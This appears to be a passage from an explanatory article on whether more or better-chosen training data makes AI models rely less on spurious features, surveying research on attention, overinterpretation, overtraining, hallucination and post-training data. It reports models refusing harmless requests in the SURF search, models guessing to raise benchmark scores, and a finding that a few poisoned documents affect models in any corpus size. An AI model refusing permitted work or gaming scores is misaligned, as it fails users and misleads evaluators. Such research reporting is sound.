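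For the first test, they compared the weights with two such measures: the gradient, which estimates how much a tiny change in each word would shift the output, and the change in the output after deleting the word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. On movie reviews, the attention weights had a correlation of 0.37 with the gradients and about 0.3 with the effect of deletion. The gradients and the effect of deletion agreed better with each other than either did with the weights. In a simpler network that processed each word separately, the correlation between the weights and the gradients was higher, at about 0.65.

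For the second test, Jain and Wallace kept the rest of the network fixed and searched for very different weights that gave almost the same output. In one negative review, the network put a high weight on "waste", but weights that emphasised "was" instead gave the same prediction. Randomly shuffling the weights for that review typically changed the output by only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the results of the first test but objected to the second. The parts of a network that compute its attention weights are trained together with the rest of the network, so replacing the weights by hand breaks the system they are supposed to explain. Alternative weights are also easy to find when an average review has 179 tokens and the network reduces them all to one number. Even if other weights would have led to the same answer,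 the actual ones may still provide *an* explanation, though not the only one.

They also checked whether the weights carry useful information by training a simple network that processed each word separately and testing it with different sets of weights. On movie reviews, its F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier, was 0.863 with equal weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself, and 0.905 with weights taken from the recurrent network. It scored 0.700 with weights from another network, which had been trained to make similar predictions to the recurrent network's while using different weights. The original weights therefore seem to carry real information about which words matter, although the alternative weights worked just as well on one of the four tasks, classifying anaemia from hospital notes.

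The reply shows that attention weights aren't arbitrary, but showing that a model uses a shortcut requires evidence that an irrelevant feature changes its answer. Both sides accept that the weights in these networks correlate only weakly with the effect of deleting a word. Some later work uses the weights to choose which parts of the input to test. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), which predicts the laws that apply to a court case, removes the sentences with the highest weights and checks whether the predictions change.

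### What removing parts of an input can show

Removing or replacing a feature tests its effect directly, but the altered input may be unlike anything in the training data. If a sentence is missing a word or a picture has a grey hole, the model's answer could change just because the input looks strange.

Testing one feature at a time can also miss a shortcut. Suppose a program labels a picture "waterbird" if it detects either webbed feet or a pond. If the picture shows a duck by a pond, hiding only the feet or only the pond doesn't change the answer, so the program appears to use neither. Researchers can avoid this problem by looking for the smallest part of the picture that produces the answer on its own, which can reveal that the pond is enough.

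In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021) ran this kind of search on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. They started with a whole picture and a trained network's prediction, then tried masking each pixel in turn. They permanently masked the pixel whose removal reduced the network's confidence least, and repeated this with the remaining pixels. The pixels masked last best support the prediction, and the smallest set that keeps confidence at 99% or more is called a sufficient input subset.

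A complete search takes more than half a million runs of the network for a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 1,024 pixels, and would take about 4 billion for an ImageNet picture of 299 by 299 pixels. The researchers therefore used gradients to choose many pixels to mask at once. This method still finds a sufficient subset, but perhaps not the smallest.

The CIFAR-10 networks needed less than 5% of the pixels on average, or about 50 scattered dots. On ImageNet, the Inception v3 network needed about 9% to reach 90% confidence, and many of those pixels lay along the borders of the picture. In a picture of a pizza, these pixels were mostly on the edge of the plate and the table, and in a picture of a traffic light they included patches of sky. Carter and colleagues call this "overinterpretation", meaning that a model finds strong evidence for a category in parts of a picture that contain nothing meaningful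 to a person.

Four people tried to classify 100 of the CIFAR-10 pictures with only 5% of the pixels left. They got 19.2% right, compared with roughly 94% for people who see the full pictures and 10% for guessing.

### Is the dataset or the model at fault?

Carter and colleagues argue that the dataset is responsible, because new networks could learn from these pixels alone. They reduced every training and test picture to the 5% of pixels that lasted longest in the search, then trained networks from scratch on the reduced pictures. The table gives the results for a network called ResNet18.

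| Pixels shown in the test | Trained on full pictures | Trained on pictures cut down in the same way |
|---|---|---|
| All | 95.2% | – |
| 5% chosen by the search | 94.8% | 95.0% |
| 5% chosen at random | 10.1% | 51.3% |

The new networks could use the patterns on unfamiliar pictures, which suggests the patterns were not just a quirk of the first network. In *Nonsense can make sense to machine-learning models*, an article about the work from MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department, Carter calls overinterpretation "a dataset problem".

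However, the search chose the pixels after the first network had processed each whole picture, so the choice can reveal the answer. For example, the search might tend to leave pixels near the top of pictures that the network classifies as ships and near the bottom of those it classifies as frogs. A new network could then score well by learning where the remaining pixels are, even if their colours were uninformative. The researchers based the search on the first network's prediction instead of the true label, so the choice of pixels doesn't reveal the right answer when that network was wrong, but it can still reveal the prediction.

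Choosing pixels at random prevents this, and the new networks then scored 51.3%. That is five times the score expected from guessing, so a few scattered pixels carry information about the category. But it is far below 95%, so the experiment does not show how much of that higher score comes from the dataset.

Two networks trained on the same dataset can also learn different patterns. When the researchers took subsets found with one ResNet18 and showed them to another, trained on the same full pictures from a different random start, it got only 25.8% right. A sufficient subset also shows only what is enough for an answer, and a network that sees the whole picture may use much more of it.

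There is some evidence that overinterpretation causes mistakes. The networks needed fewer pixels to reach a given confidence on pictures they got wrong than on those they got right. When the researchers randomly blanked out a fifth of the pixels in training and testing, the networks needed more pixels to reach that confidence, and ResNet18's accuracy on noisy and blurred pictures rose from 75.1% to 80.4%. Its accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by about a percentage point.

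Carter and colleagues did not vary dataset size, so they provide no direct evidence about the effect of adding data. But if the patterns come from how people collected the pictures, collecting more pictures in the same way would preserve them.

### Bright spots in the background

The word "attention" is especially misleading for vision transformers, which divide a picture into small square patches and treat each as a token. Maps of their attention weights often show a few bright spots in the sky or on a blank wall, so the model appears to rely on the background.

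*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) traced these spots to tokens whose lists of numbers have an unusually large norm, or overall size. In the largest model of DINOv2, the family that did best on altered pictures, about 2% of the tokens had a norm roughly ten times the usual one. These tokens appeared in patches that looked much like their neighbours, typically in plain background.

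To find out what these tokens contained, the researchers trained simple classifiers on single tokens. The classifiers identified a patch's position 41.7% of the time from an ordinary token and 22.8% of the time from a high-norm token. High-norm tokens were much better for identifying the subject of the whole picture, with 79.1% accuracy on a test of aircraft types, compared with 17.1% for ordinary tokens. The researchers interpret this to mean that the model discards the details of patches that hold little information and reuses their tokens to store information about the whole image. A bright spot in the sky may therefore hold information about the aircraft, and isn't evidence that the model has learned a shortcut from the sky.

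Darcet and colleagues varied training length and model size, but not the amount of data. The high-norm tokens appeared only after about a third of training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes. The researchers could not fully determine what caused these tokens, since the training method also seemed to matter.

They added a few blank tokens, called registers, in which the model could store this information, and the stray tokens disappeared. DINOv2's accuracy on ImageNet rose slightly, from 84.3% to 84.8%, and its score on a test of locating objects without labels rose from 35.3 to 55.4. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) describes how to remove the stray tokens without retraining, by editing the activity of the neurons that create them, and points out that these tokens are similar to attention sinks in language models.

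### When longer training blurs local detail

Even with registers, a model can get worse at some tasks as training continues. In *DINOv3* (2025), Siméoni, Vo and colleagues at Meta trained a vision transformer with 6.7 billion parameters for a million steps. Its accuracy at classifying whole ImageNet pictures kept improving, but its ability to identify which parts of a picture belong to which object declined after about 200,000 steps and eventually fell below its early level.

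The researchers compared the features of one image patch with those of all the others. At 200,000 training steps, its features were similar mainly to those of relevant patches. By 600,000 steps, they were also similar to those of many irrelevant patches. The patch features had become more like the model's summary of the whole image and had lost some of the information about their own part of it.

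The experiment varied training length and kept the pool of images fixed. At 4,096 images a step, the first 200,000 steps cover about 820 million images, and one part of the pool alone held 1.7 billion. Much of the data was therefore probably still new to the model when the decline began, which makes repetition an unlikely cause. It also means the experiment can't show whether the number of steps or the number of different images was responsible.

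To repair the damage, Siméoni and colleagues developed a method called Gram anchoring. It takes an earlier version of the model that still had good local features, computes the similarity between every pair of patches in a picture, and penalises the current model for departing from those similarities:

penalty = sum over all pairs of (current similarity − earlier similarity)²

If two patches had a similarity of 0.2 in the earlier version and have 0.7 now, the pair adds 0.25 to the penalty. The features can keep changing as long as the similarities stay close to their earlier values. The researchers applied the penalty after a million steps, and results on tasks that need local detail improved significantly within 10,000 more steps.

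Others have since used the method, with mixed results. *HERO* (2026) applies it to a model for cancer tissue images. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that the method's effects seem to depend on the model's size and on the reference features the model has to match.

This is good evidence that one kind of performance can decline during long training while the main score improves. But the model lost local detail, which is different from starting to rely on an insignificant feature, and Siméoni and colleagues fixed the problem without changing the data.

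Training time can affect a model's use of shortcuts more directly. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) tracked a network during training on the Waterbirds pictures and found that the background's contribution to its output settled much sooner than the bird's. Before the bird's contribution settles, the background can dominate as a shortcut simply because the network has had too little time to learn the bird's features.

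The kind of training matters as well. In October 2026, Radar Digital's *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study indicates* described an experiment by Redad Mehdi and colleagues at Case Western Reserve University. Two networks estimated the proportions of two crystal structures in a titanium alloy from X-ray diffraction patterns. Both had first trained on ImageNet photographs, and one had also trained on simulated diffraction patterns. The researchers then trained both on the same 250 real patterns. The networks were similarly accurate, but robustness tests and attention maps indicated that the one without simulated training used background texture and pixel noise, while the other used the peaks produced by the crystals. Here, additional relevant training data seems to have moved a model towards the core feature.

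### Experiments that change only the amount of data

Few experiments, especially recent ones, change only the size of the dataset and measure which features a model relies on. A clear example is the 2026 digit experiments by Marty and colleagues, in which models relied more on watermarks as the dataset grew.

Gu and colleagues isolated the amount of data, but they measured attention weights. They trained small language models of the same design for the same number of steps on between 50 million and 5 billion tokens. Each model processed about 20 billion tokens in total, so the smallest dataset repeated 400 times and the largest four times. The attention sink disappeared in models trained on little data, while 18% of heads had one in the model trained on 5 billion tokens.

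More data caused models to put more attention on a token with no special importance, which confirms the sceptical claim only on a literal reading. This attention sink contributes almost nothing to the output, so the result doesn't show that the models relied on that token to make their predictions.

*FiLoRA* (2026) compares 1,000 and 10,000 variations of the instructions given to a model, and measures how well core and spurious features separate the possible answers. With 10,000 variations, both kinds of feature separated the answers less well, by a similar amount. This measures whether the features contain information about the answer, not whether the model uses it.

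An older study of language models, *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020), comes closer to measuring reliance, and its result supports using more data. It tested models pretrained on different amounts of text, starting at a million words. The researchers taught each model a classification task that it could solve with either a surface feature of the sentence or a linguistic one, such as the grammatical form of a word. They added varying numbers of training examples in which only the linguistic feature gave the right answer, then tested which feature the model had adopted.

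Even models with relatively little pretraining could represent both linguistic and surface features. They began to prefer the linguistic features only with more than a billion words of pretraining, and the preference grew stronger with more text. Models with more pretraining also needed fewer of the extra examples to stop relying on the surface feature, while the model trained on a million words never fully switched. The preference varied considerably between pairs of features, and the models may have differed in more than their training text. Still, in this case more data made the models more likely to use the feature researchers would want.

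## Has more training text made language models more reliable?

In the study just described, extra pretraining text made language models more likely to rely on grammar than on surface features. But the models people use have also gone through post-training, which teaches them to follow instructions, answer questions and refuse harmful requests. Pretraining uses trillions of tokens of general text, while post-training uses far fewer examples, which developers write or choose to teach these behaviours. More data can therefore have different effects at the two stages.

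### When longer pretraining makes the finished model worse

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested whether the benefit of extra pretraining remains after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, targeted dataset. They used OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, because its developers had released copies saved at intervals during pretraining. The researchers fine-tuned each copy to follow instructions, choosing for each the learning rate (how much each training step changes the parameters) that gave the best results on that task.

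Before fine-tuning, more text improved the model on every task the team tested. After fine-tuning, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens did slightly worse than the copy trained on 2.3 trillion, scoring up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction-following, and 2% lower on ARC, a set of questions. It had dropped to the level of a copy trained on half as much text, 1.5 trillion tokens. The researchers call this "catastrophic overtraining", though that term is too strong for a loss of 2 or 3%.

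The decline began at about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 per parameter, compared with the roughly 20 per parameter recommended on the basis of the Chinchilla experiments. OLMo's 7-billion-parameter model showed no decline up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 per parameter. Nobody has established how the turning point depends on model size. If it rises in proportion, a 7-billion-parameter model would reach it at about 17.5 trillion tokens, and the small Llama 3 model, trained on 1,875 tokens per parameter, would still be below the 2,500 at which the decline begins.

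The released copies came from one training run whose learning rate shrank over time, so the later copies differed in more than the amount of text. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues trained small models from scratch on between 4 and 128 billion tokens and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the finished parameters. The more text a model had trained on, the more the noise damaged its ability to predict text. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also did more damage to models that had trained on more text.

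In a follow-up from the same group, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, approximate the damage as

rise in loss ≈ ½ × (distance moved)² × curvature

The distance is how far fine-tuning moves the parameters, and the curvature is how sharply the original loss bends upwards in that direction. For example, suppose fine-tuning moves the parameters of two models by 0.2. The first has a loss of 3.0 and a curvature of 5, so its loss rises by ½ × 0.2² × 5 = 0.1, to 3.1. The second has trained for longer and has a lower loss, 2.9, but a curvature of 25. Its loss rises by 0.5, to 3.4, which makes it worse than the first model after fine-tuning.

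### Is the extra text to blame?

A lower learning rate in fine-tuning changes the parameters less and so does less damage, but the model may learn the new task less well. Even when Springer and colleagues chose the best rate for the new task, long pretraining eventually worsened the small models' general text prediction after fine-tuning on four of the six tasks.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, trace the problem to the way developers lower the learning rate during pretraining. They estimated curvature at different points in the pretraining of five models. Two of these, Apertus 8B and SmolLM 3B, were trained at a constant learning rate for most of their training. Their curvature stayed steady during that period, even as the amount of text grew, and rose steeply once the rate began to fall. From that same point, fine-tuning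 also caused SmolLM to lose much more of its earlier ability.

This is good evidence that the number of tokens isn't the only cause, though Rofin and colleagues say they cannot claim to have proved the cause. The final learning rate can't be the whole explanation either, because Springer's small models all finished at a learning rate of zero, and those trained on more text were still more fragile. Longer runs with a falling learning rate also spend more steps at low rates, so the effects of more text and low learning rates are hard to separate.

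The problem seems fixable without removing text. Watts and colleagues used a training method called sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). At each step, SAM finds a small change to the parameters that would raise the loss, works out which adjustment would lower the loss from there, and applies that adjustment to the original parameters. This favours parameter values where small changes do little harm. In a 60-million-parameter model trained on 192 billion tokens, fine-tuning on computer code raised the original loss by 0.1 with SAM and by 0.5 with the standard method. SAM's advantage grew with the amount of pretraining text.

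The team also trained a larger model, OLMo-2-1B, on 50 billion tokens beyond its original 4 trillion. When later fine-tuned on mathematics, the version trained with SAM lost 31% less of its general ability than the version trained with the standard method. Rofin and colleagues suggest other remedies, such as never lowering the learning rate. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests that option on billion-parameter models with 2 trillion tokens.

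Overtraining supports the strong form of the sceptical claim in one respect, because models trained on more text performed worse on average after ordinary fine-tuning. But they got worse because their parameters became fragile, and none of these experiments indicates that they relied more on insignificant features.

### Facts that appear only once

A model can make things up even if fine-tuning doesn't degrade it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that some of these errors, known as hallucinations, follow from the statistics of the training text. Their argument concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which a model can't work out from other information.

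Imagine a training set with 20 statements about birthdays. Eight are about Ana, five about Ben, three about Cleo, and one each about four other people. The singleton rate is the share of statements whose subject appears only once, here 4 out of 20, or 20%. By a rule that goes back to Alan Turing, this is also an estimate of the chance that the next statement from the same source will be about somebody new. (The denominator is the number of statements. Four of the seven people, or 57%, appear only once, but that isn't the singleton rate.)

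A base model, which has had only pretraining, learns to produce text with roughly the same frequencies as its source. If a fifth of new birthday statements concern people the model has no information about, about a fifth of the birthday statements it produces will too, and it will have to guess those dates. Since only one of 365 dates is right, nearly all those guesses will be wrong. The model should therefore be wrong on at least about 20% of birthday statements, even if its training text contains no mistakes.

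Kalai and colleagues prove this by comparing writing statements with judging them. Any language model can judge statements by accepting those to which it gives a high enough probability. They show that when half the statements it judges are true, a model's error rate in writing is at least about twice its error rate in judging. A model with no information about somebody's birthday will misjudge half the statements about it, so its error rate when writing that birthday is close to 100%.

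The full result, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

error rate ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the singleton rate, W is the number of possible wrong answers to each question, N is the number of training statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. With a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates and 100 million statements, the floor is 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015 = 18%, minus δ. With a million statements it is about 8%, minus δ, because the third term, which allows for an unrepresentative sample, is larger when there are fewer statements.

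### What more text can do about rare facts

More text lowers this floor if it repeats rare facts. Suppose 1,000 famous people account for 80% of birthday statements, and a million obscure people share the other 20% equally. As the number of statements grows, most obscure people soon appear more than once. But a larger collection might also include more obscure people. The last column covers the case where their number grows in proportion to the text.

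| Training statements | Singleton rate, one million obscure people | Singleton rate, number of obscure people grows with the text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| 10 million | 2.7% | 16.4% |
| 100 million | below 0.1% | 16.4% |

Real text probably lies somewhere between the two. The model in the last column can still recall far more birthdays at the end than at the beginning, but unfamiliar people appear just as often. More text also can't supply a fact that nobody has written down, and it doesn't reliably dilute harmful material. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported in 2025 that a small number of harmful documents affected models about as much in a large corpus as in a small one.

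The first version of the argument, in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), relied on the assumption that all statements missing from the training text were equally likely to be true. That isn't so for many facts. For example, a model can work out that 2.3 is smaller than 8.7 without having seen that comparison. *Innovation* (2026) points out that a version of the bound with weaker assumptions no longer sets a meaningful limit once the corpus is large enough compared with the number of possible statements missing from it.

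Removing rare facts from the training data would be a poor solution because the model would know less and might also make fewer correct scientific discoveries. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, trained models on materials science and genomics data with different shares of facts that appeared only once. They tested the models on results that appeared after the models' knowledge cutoff. A larger share of these facts consistently led to more correct discoveries.

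Discoveries and hallucinations are both statements that go beyond the training data. A model should produce about one falsehood per discovery if half of the new ideas it considers plausible are true, and about nine if only a tenth are true.

### Why models guess instead of admitting they don't know

The floor applies to base models. A finished system can avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but post-training hasn't always encouraged that. *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) compared earlier and later models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. The later models gave more correct answers and were less sensitive to how people worded a question. But earlier models had often avoided questions they couldn't answer, while later ones tended to give plausible wrong answers, and people checking those answers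 often missed the mistakes. The later models still made some errors even on easy tasks.

The models differed in size, training text and post-training, so the result can't show what more text would do on its own. It was a warning about how developers were building models in general, though the title sounds like the strong form of the sceptical claim.

Kalai and colleagues later offered an explanation based on how models are tested, which has little to do with the amount of training text. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that guesses when uncertain will outscore an otherwise identical one that answers "I don't know". Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for that answer and one gave partial credit. Developers who try to raise these scores will tend to produce models that guess.

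Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, the deduction is 9 points. A model that is 80% confident would score 0.8 − 9 × 0.2 = −1 point on average by answering, so it should abstain, while one that is 95% confident would score 0.95 − 9 × 0.05 = 0.5 and should answer.

Post-training can also damage calibration. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The pretrained model's confidence matched its accuracy well, but the match was worse after reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training that rewards preferred outputs. Pretraining encourages calibration directly, because a model that is consistently too confident or too cautious could lower its loss by adjusting its probabilities.

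### Accidental lessons in post-training data

Post-training data can also teach behaviour that nobody intended. Developers usually assemble it from separate batches, each designed to teach one thing, such as writing code or correcting false statements. The batches also differ by accident, and a model can learn those differences. Murray, Qi and colleagues give many examples in *Chunky Post-Training* (February 2026). When they asked Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5+8=13, it answered that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. Claude Opus 4.5 could treat a message about a child locked in a room and a friend crying as an amusing riddle.

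Small changes in wording had a large effect on the answers. Haiku denied that 2+5=7 in all 20 trials when the question began "Is it correct that", but in none when it began "Is it true that".

The team found such failures with a search program called SURF. A researcher first describes the failure to look for, such as contradicting a user who is right. In each round, a language model writes about 360 prompts, each combining up to five features, such as formal vocabulary or a demand for a yes-or-no answer. A second language model scores the responses from 0 to 100 by how clearly they show the failure. In the next round, SURF uses the features that produced the highest scores more often. The search runs for up to 20 rounds and keeps the worst cases.

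The table gives the share of each search's 75 final outputs that actually showed the failure, for some of the models tested. Tülu 3 is an open model based on Meta's Llama 3.1.

| Model | Wrongly contradicts the user | Refuses a harmless request | Uses code unnecessarily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52% | 100% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 100% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9% | 1% | 32% |
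| GPT-5.1 | 23% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 | 12% | 13% | 12% |
| Tülu 3 | 85% | 97% | 47% |

SURF looks for prompts that cause trouble, so these rates don't show how often the models fail in everyday use. The 52% for Haiku means that about half of the prompts SURF ended up with produced a real failure. The failures were repeatable, however. When the researchers reworded the 45 worst prompts from each of nine searches in 20 ways and collected 100 responses to each version, the average failure rate was generally in the tens of percent. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a conversation with Claude, greatly reduced the failures but didn't eliminate them.

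### Tracing a failure back to the data

Only Tülu 3's developers had released all their post-training data, so Murray and colleagues used that data to look for causes. Their second program, TURF, starts with a bad response and identifies what is wrong with it, for example that it contains code nobody asked for. It finds the 1,000 training responses that most closely match that description, then counts how often different features appear in the corresponding prompts. The feature that appears most often, and is also present in the prompt that failed, is the suspected trigger.

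Tülu 3 wrote unwanted code in response to formal language. The word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in its training data, and 85% of those uses came from a single coding dataset. The model had apparently learned to associate elaborate vocabulary with requests for code.

To test whether the data caused such failures, the researchers changed it and trained new models. One batch of about 11,000 prompts taught Tülu 3 to challenge users' mistakes. About 250 of them asked when someone had invented a thing they hadn't, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the correct response was to deny that they had. Tülu 3 then denied true cases too, such as Benjamin Franklin's invention of the lightning rod.

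The new models denied fewer real inventions when the researchers used fewer false examples or added examples with real inventors. In every case, the models still rejected more than 90% of the false claims. Leaving out the rest of the batch also made them less likely to contradict users in general, so different parts of the data had reinforced each other's effects.

This is direct evidence for the strong form of the sceptical claim in a language model. Adding more one-sided examples strengthened a shortcut based on the form of the question, which has no bearing on who invented what. The results also show that more data can fix this problem. As in the bird example, the balance between the two kinds of example determined which rule the model learned. These experiments did not include the later reinforcement learning, which weakened some accidental lessons in Tülu 3 and strengthened others.

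Murray and colleagues also compared Tülu 3 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The smallest followed the accidental patterns most consistently, but all three had clearly learned them. All three were fine-tuned on the same data, so the comparison tests the effect of model size but not of dataset size.

### Irrelevant details in test questions

If a model responds to the form of a question, changing that form should change its score even when the correct answer stays the same. Murray and colleagues tested this by adding headings such as "Context:", which Tülu 3's training data often paired with one-word answers, to 1,500 logic questions. Tülu 3 used 70% fewer tokens in its responses, often skipping the reasoning, and its accuracy fell by 14%. The headings hardly affected Qwen2-7B, which had different training data.

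The team had a similar result with LaTeX, a system for typesetting mathematics. In one of Tülu 3's mathematics datasets, 23% of prompts contained LaTeX, compared with 0.07% in the others, and 65% of responses used a Python algebra tool that Tülu 3 cannot access. When the team added LaTeX to ordinary questions, the model used the tool's commands 50% more often, made up the commands' results, and got more answers wrong.

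The best-known test of this kind, introduced in *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh et al., 2024), adds seemingly relevant details to school mathematics problems without changing the answers. A problem might say that Maya baked 24 rolls on Monday and 30 on Tuesday, and that 6 of Tuesday's rolls were slightly burnt, then ask how many she baked. The answer is 54, but a model that subtracts the burnt rolls will answer 48.

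Accuracy fell significantly, and more for newer models than for older ones. The researchers also showed models eight worked solutions to the same problem with the extra statement removed. Some then did much better, including a few that had scored lower on the ordinary problems, so scores on those problems weren't a good guide to how well a model handled irrelevant statements.

*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) rebuilt the test and separated several possible causes. The table compares accuracy on the altered problems with accuracy on the originals. The first row is calculated from the paper's statement that misleading details lowered accuracy about 1.5 times as much as other additions containing numbers when models answered directly, and about twice as much when they reasoned step by step.

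| Added text | Answering directly | Reasoning step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Seemingly relevant detail | about −10 points | about −10 points |
| Filler with numbers | −6.7 points | −5.2 points |
| Filler without numbers | no clear change | no clear change |

Filler did these models measurable harm only when it contained numbers. A likely reason is that school problems rarely include a number that pupils don't need, so using every number works on most of the examples a model has trained on. More problems of the same kind would reinforce that rule, while problems with unnecessary numbers would contradict it. This explanation is an inference, because neither study changed the training data.

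### Which improvements come from more data?

Language models have become much more accurate overall, and some of that improvement clearly comes from more text. OLMo-1B's steady improvement before fine-tuning is some of the cleaner evidence, because the copies compared had the same design and came from the same training run. However, the extra training steps and the falling learning rate may explain part of the gain. The scores are also averages, so they don't show which kinds of question the model improved on most.

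For factual questions, the benefit depends on whether the new text repeats the facts people ask about. According to Kalai and colleagues, large models seldom make mistakes about facts that appear often in their training text, such as Einstein's birthday. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) trained very simple language models on 10,000 statements about films and varied the share that appeared only once. The models produced almost no false statements when every training statement was repeated, but about half of what they produced was false when every training statement appeared only once.

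The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned larger language models on short biographies. The simple models all trained on the same number of statements, so their gains came from repetition and not from a larger dataset. Repeating facts more often in a dataset of fixed size leaves room for fewer different facts. Developers who double their text could get more repetition or more different facts, depending on how much of the new material covers facts already in the dataset.

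Miao and Kearns also repeated a small part of the training data, as little as 5%, to make the models overconfident about it. This reduced false statements by up to 40% without lowering accuracy, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of eight set-ups. It worked by moving probability from unfamiliar statements to familiar ones, which worsened calibration, the match between the models' probabilities and the frequency of facts in the world. A user who needs good calibration might therefore not prefer the altered model, even though it makes fewer false statements.

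The clearest gain from more post-training data came in the invention experiment, where adding examples with real inventors reduced the false denials without a bigger model or a new training method.

Some other improvements have little to do with the amount of training text. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason step by step, spells the word out and reliably finds the single D. A language model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, so it has trouble counting the letters unless it first separates them. If the two models had similar training text, as Kalai and colleagues assume, R1 succeeds because of how it reasons.

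SURF found many more wrongful contradictions and refusals in Claude Haiku 4.5 than in Opus 4.5, but this difference is harder to explain. Opus is larger and more capable, but Anthropic hasn't released the training data for either model. Opus may have trained on more text, on better-balanced examples or with a different method, and nobody outside the company can tell which of these made it more reliable.

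## Can better-chosen data do what more data does not?

Tülu 3 tended to deny real inventions because its training examples were one-sided, and a better balance of examples reduced the problem. This is an example of data curation, which means selecting, filtering, balancing or weighting training data instead of using all of it. Data quality, which advocates of curation often say matters more than quantity, can mean at least four things, and a dataset can improve in one sense while getting worse in another.

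### Four meanings of quality

In the simplest sense, better-chosen data is data with correct labels. A developer could remove doubtful labels from a set of bird photographs by dropping every photograph on which two annotators disagree. But many of the dropped photographs would show birds in fog, at dusk or half hidden by reeds, so the model would learn from a narrower range of conditions.

Quality can also mean relevance, or how closely the examples resemble the cases the model will be used on. For a program that counts birds at one lake, photographs from that lake are the most relevant. But nearly all the waterbirds in them will be on water, which creates a strong spurious correlation between waterbirds and water backgrounds.

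Other people take "better-chosen" to mean more diverse, with data from a wider range of places, cameras and conditions. Adding a second hospital's chest X-rays to a collection makes it more diverse, but it can also create a link between hospital and disease that neither hospital's data contained on its own.

Some people use "better data" to mean data without spurious correlations. The Waterbirds dataset consists of cut-out birds pasted onto photographs of other places, and a developer could use the same technique to give every bird a random background. That would break the link between the birds and the scenery, but the model would be trained on pictures unlike any that a camera will take.

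Most selection methods score each example and keep either the highest or the lowest scoring ones, so a method improves whichever of these properties its score reflects.

### Pruning by difficulty

If ten times as much data lowers error only slightly, the model must learn little new from many of the added examples. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) asked in *Beyond neural scaling laws* how many such examples a developer could throw away.

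They began with a theory of a very simple classifier, which multiplies each number in the input by a weight, adds up the results and predicts one of two classes from the sign of the total. The developer trains a trial version briefly and uses it to compute a margin for every example:

margin = label × (weight₁ × input₁ + weight₂ × input₂ + …)

Each label is +1 or −1. Suppose the trial version has weights of 3 and 4. An example with inputs 2 and 1 and label +1 has a margin of 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10, so it is easy. An example with inputs 1 and −0.5 and the same label has a margin of 3 × 1 + 4 × (−0.5) = 1, so it is hard. The developer ranks the examples by margin, keeps only the easiest or only the hardest, and trains a new classifier on them from scratch.

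It is better to keep the hard examples when there is plenty of data, because they show exactly where one class ends and the other begins. With little data, the easy examples are more useful because the model hasn't yet learned the basics. The same was true of a network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs.

The theory also predicted that error could fall exponentially with the number of examples kept, much faster than under the usual scaling laws. For this to happen, the developer must keep a smaller fraction of larger datasets and rank the examples almost perfectly. If the trial version's weights point 10 degrees away from the right direction, keeping less than 24% of a very large dataset brings no further gain. At 20 degrees, the limit is 46%.

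On ImageNet, the gains were smaller. The table shows how often the right category was among a network's five best guesses, for two of the rankings the team tried. One ranks examples by memorisation, which is how much including an example in the training set raises the chance that the model labels it correctly. The other needs no labels. It groups similar pictures into clusters and treats those far from the centre of their cluster as hard. A network trained on all of ImageNet scored 90.8%.

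| Share of ImageNet kept | Chosen at random | Hardest by memorisation | Hardest by distance from cluster centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89.8% | 90.2% | 90.2% |
| 80% | 89.9% | 90.7% | 90.5% |
| 70% | 89.1% | 89.8% | 89.5% |
| 60% | 88.2% | 89.0% | 88.5% |

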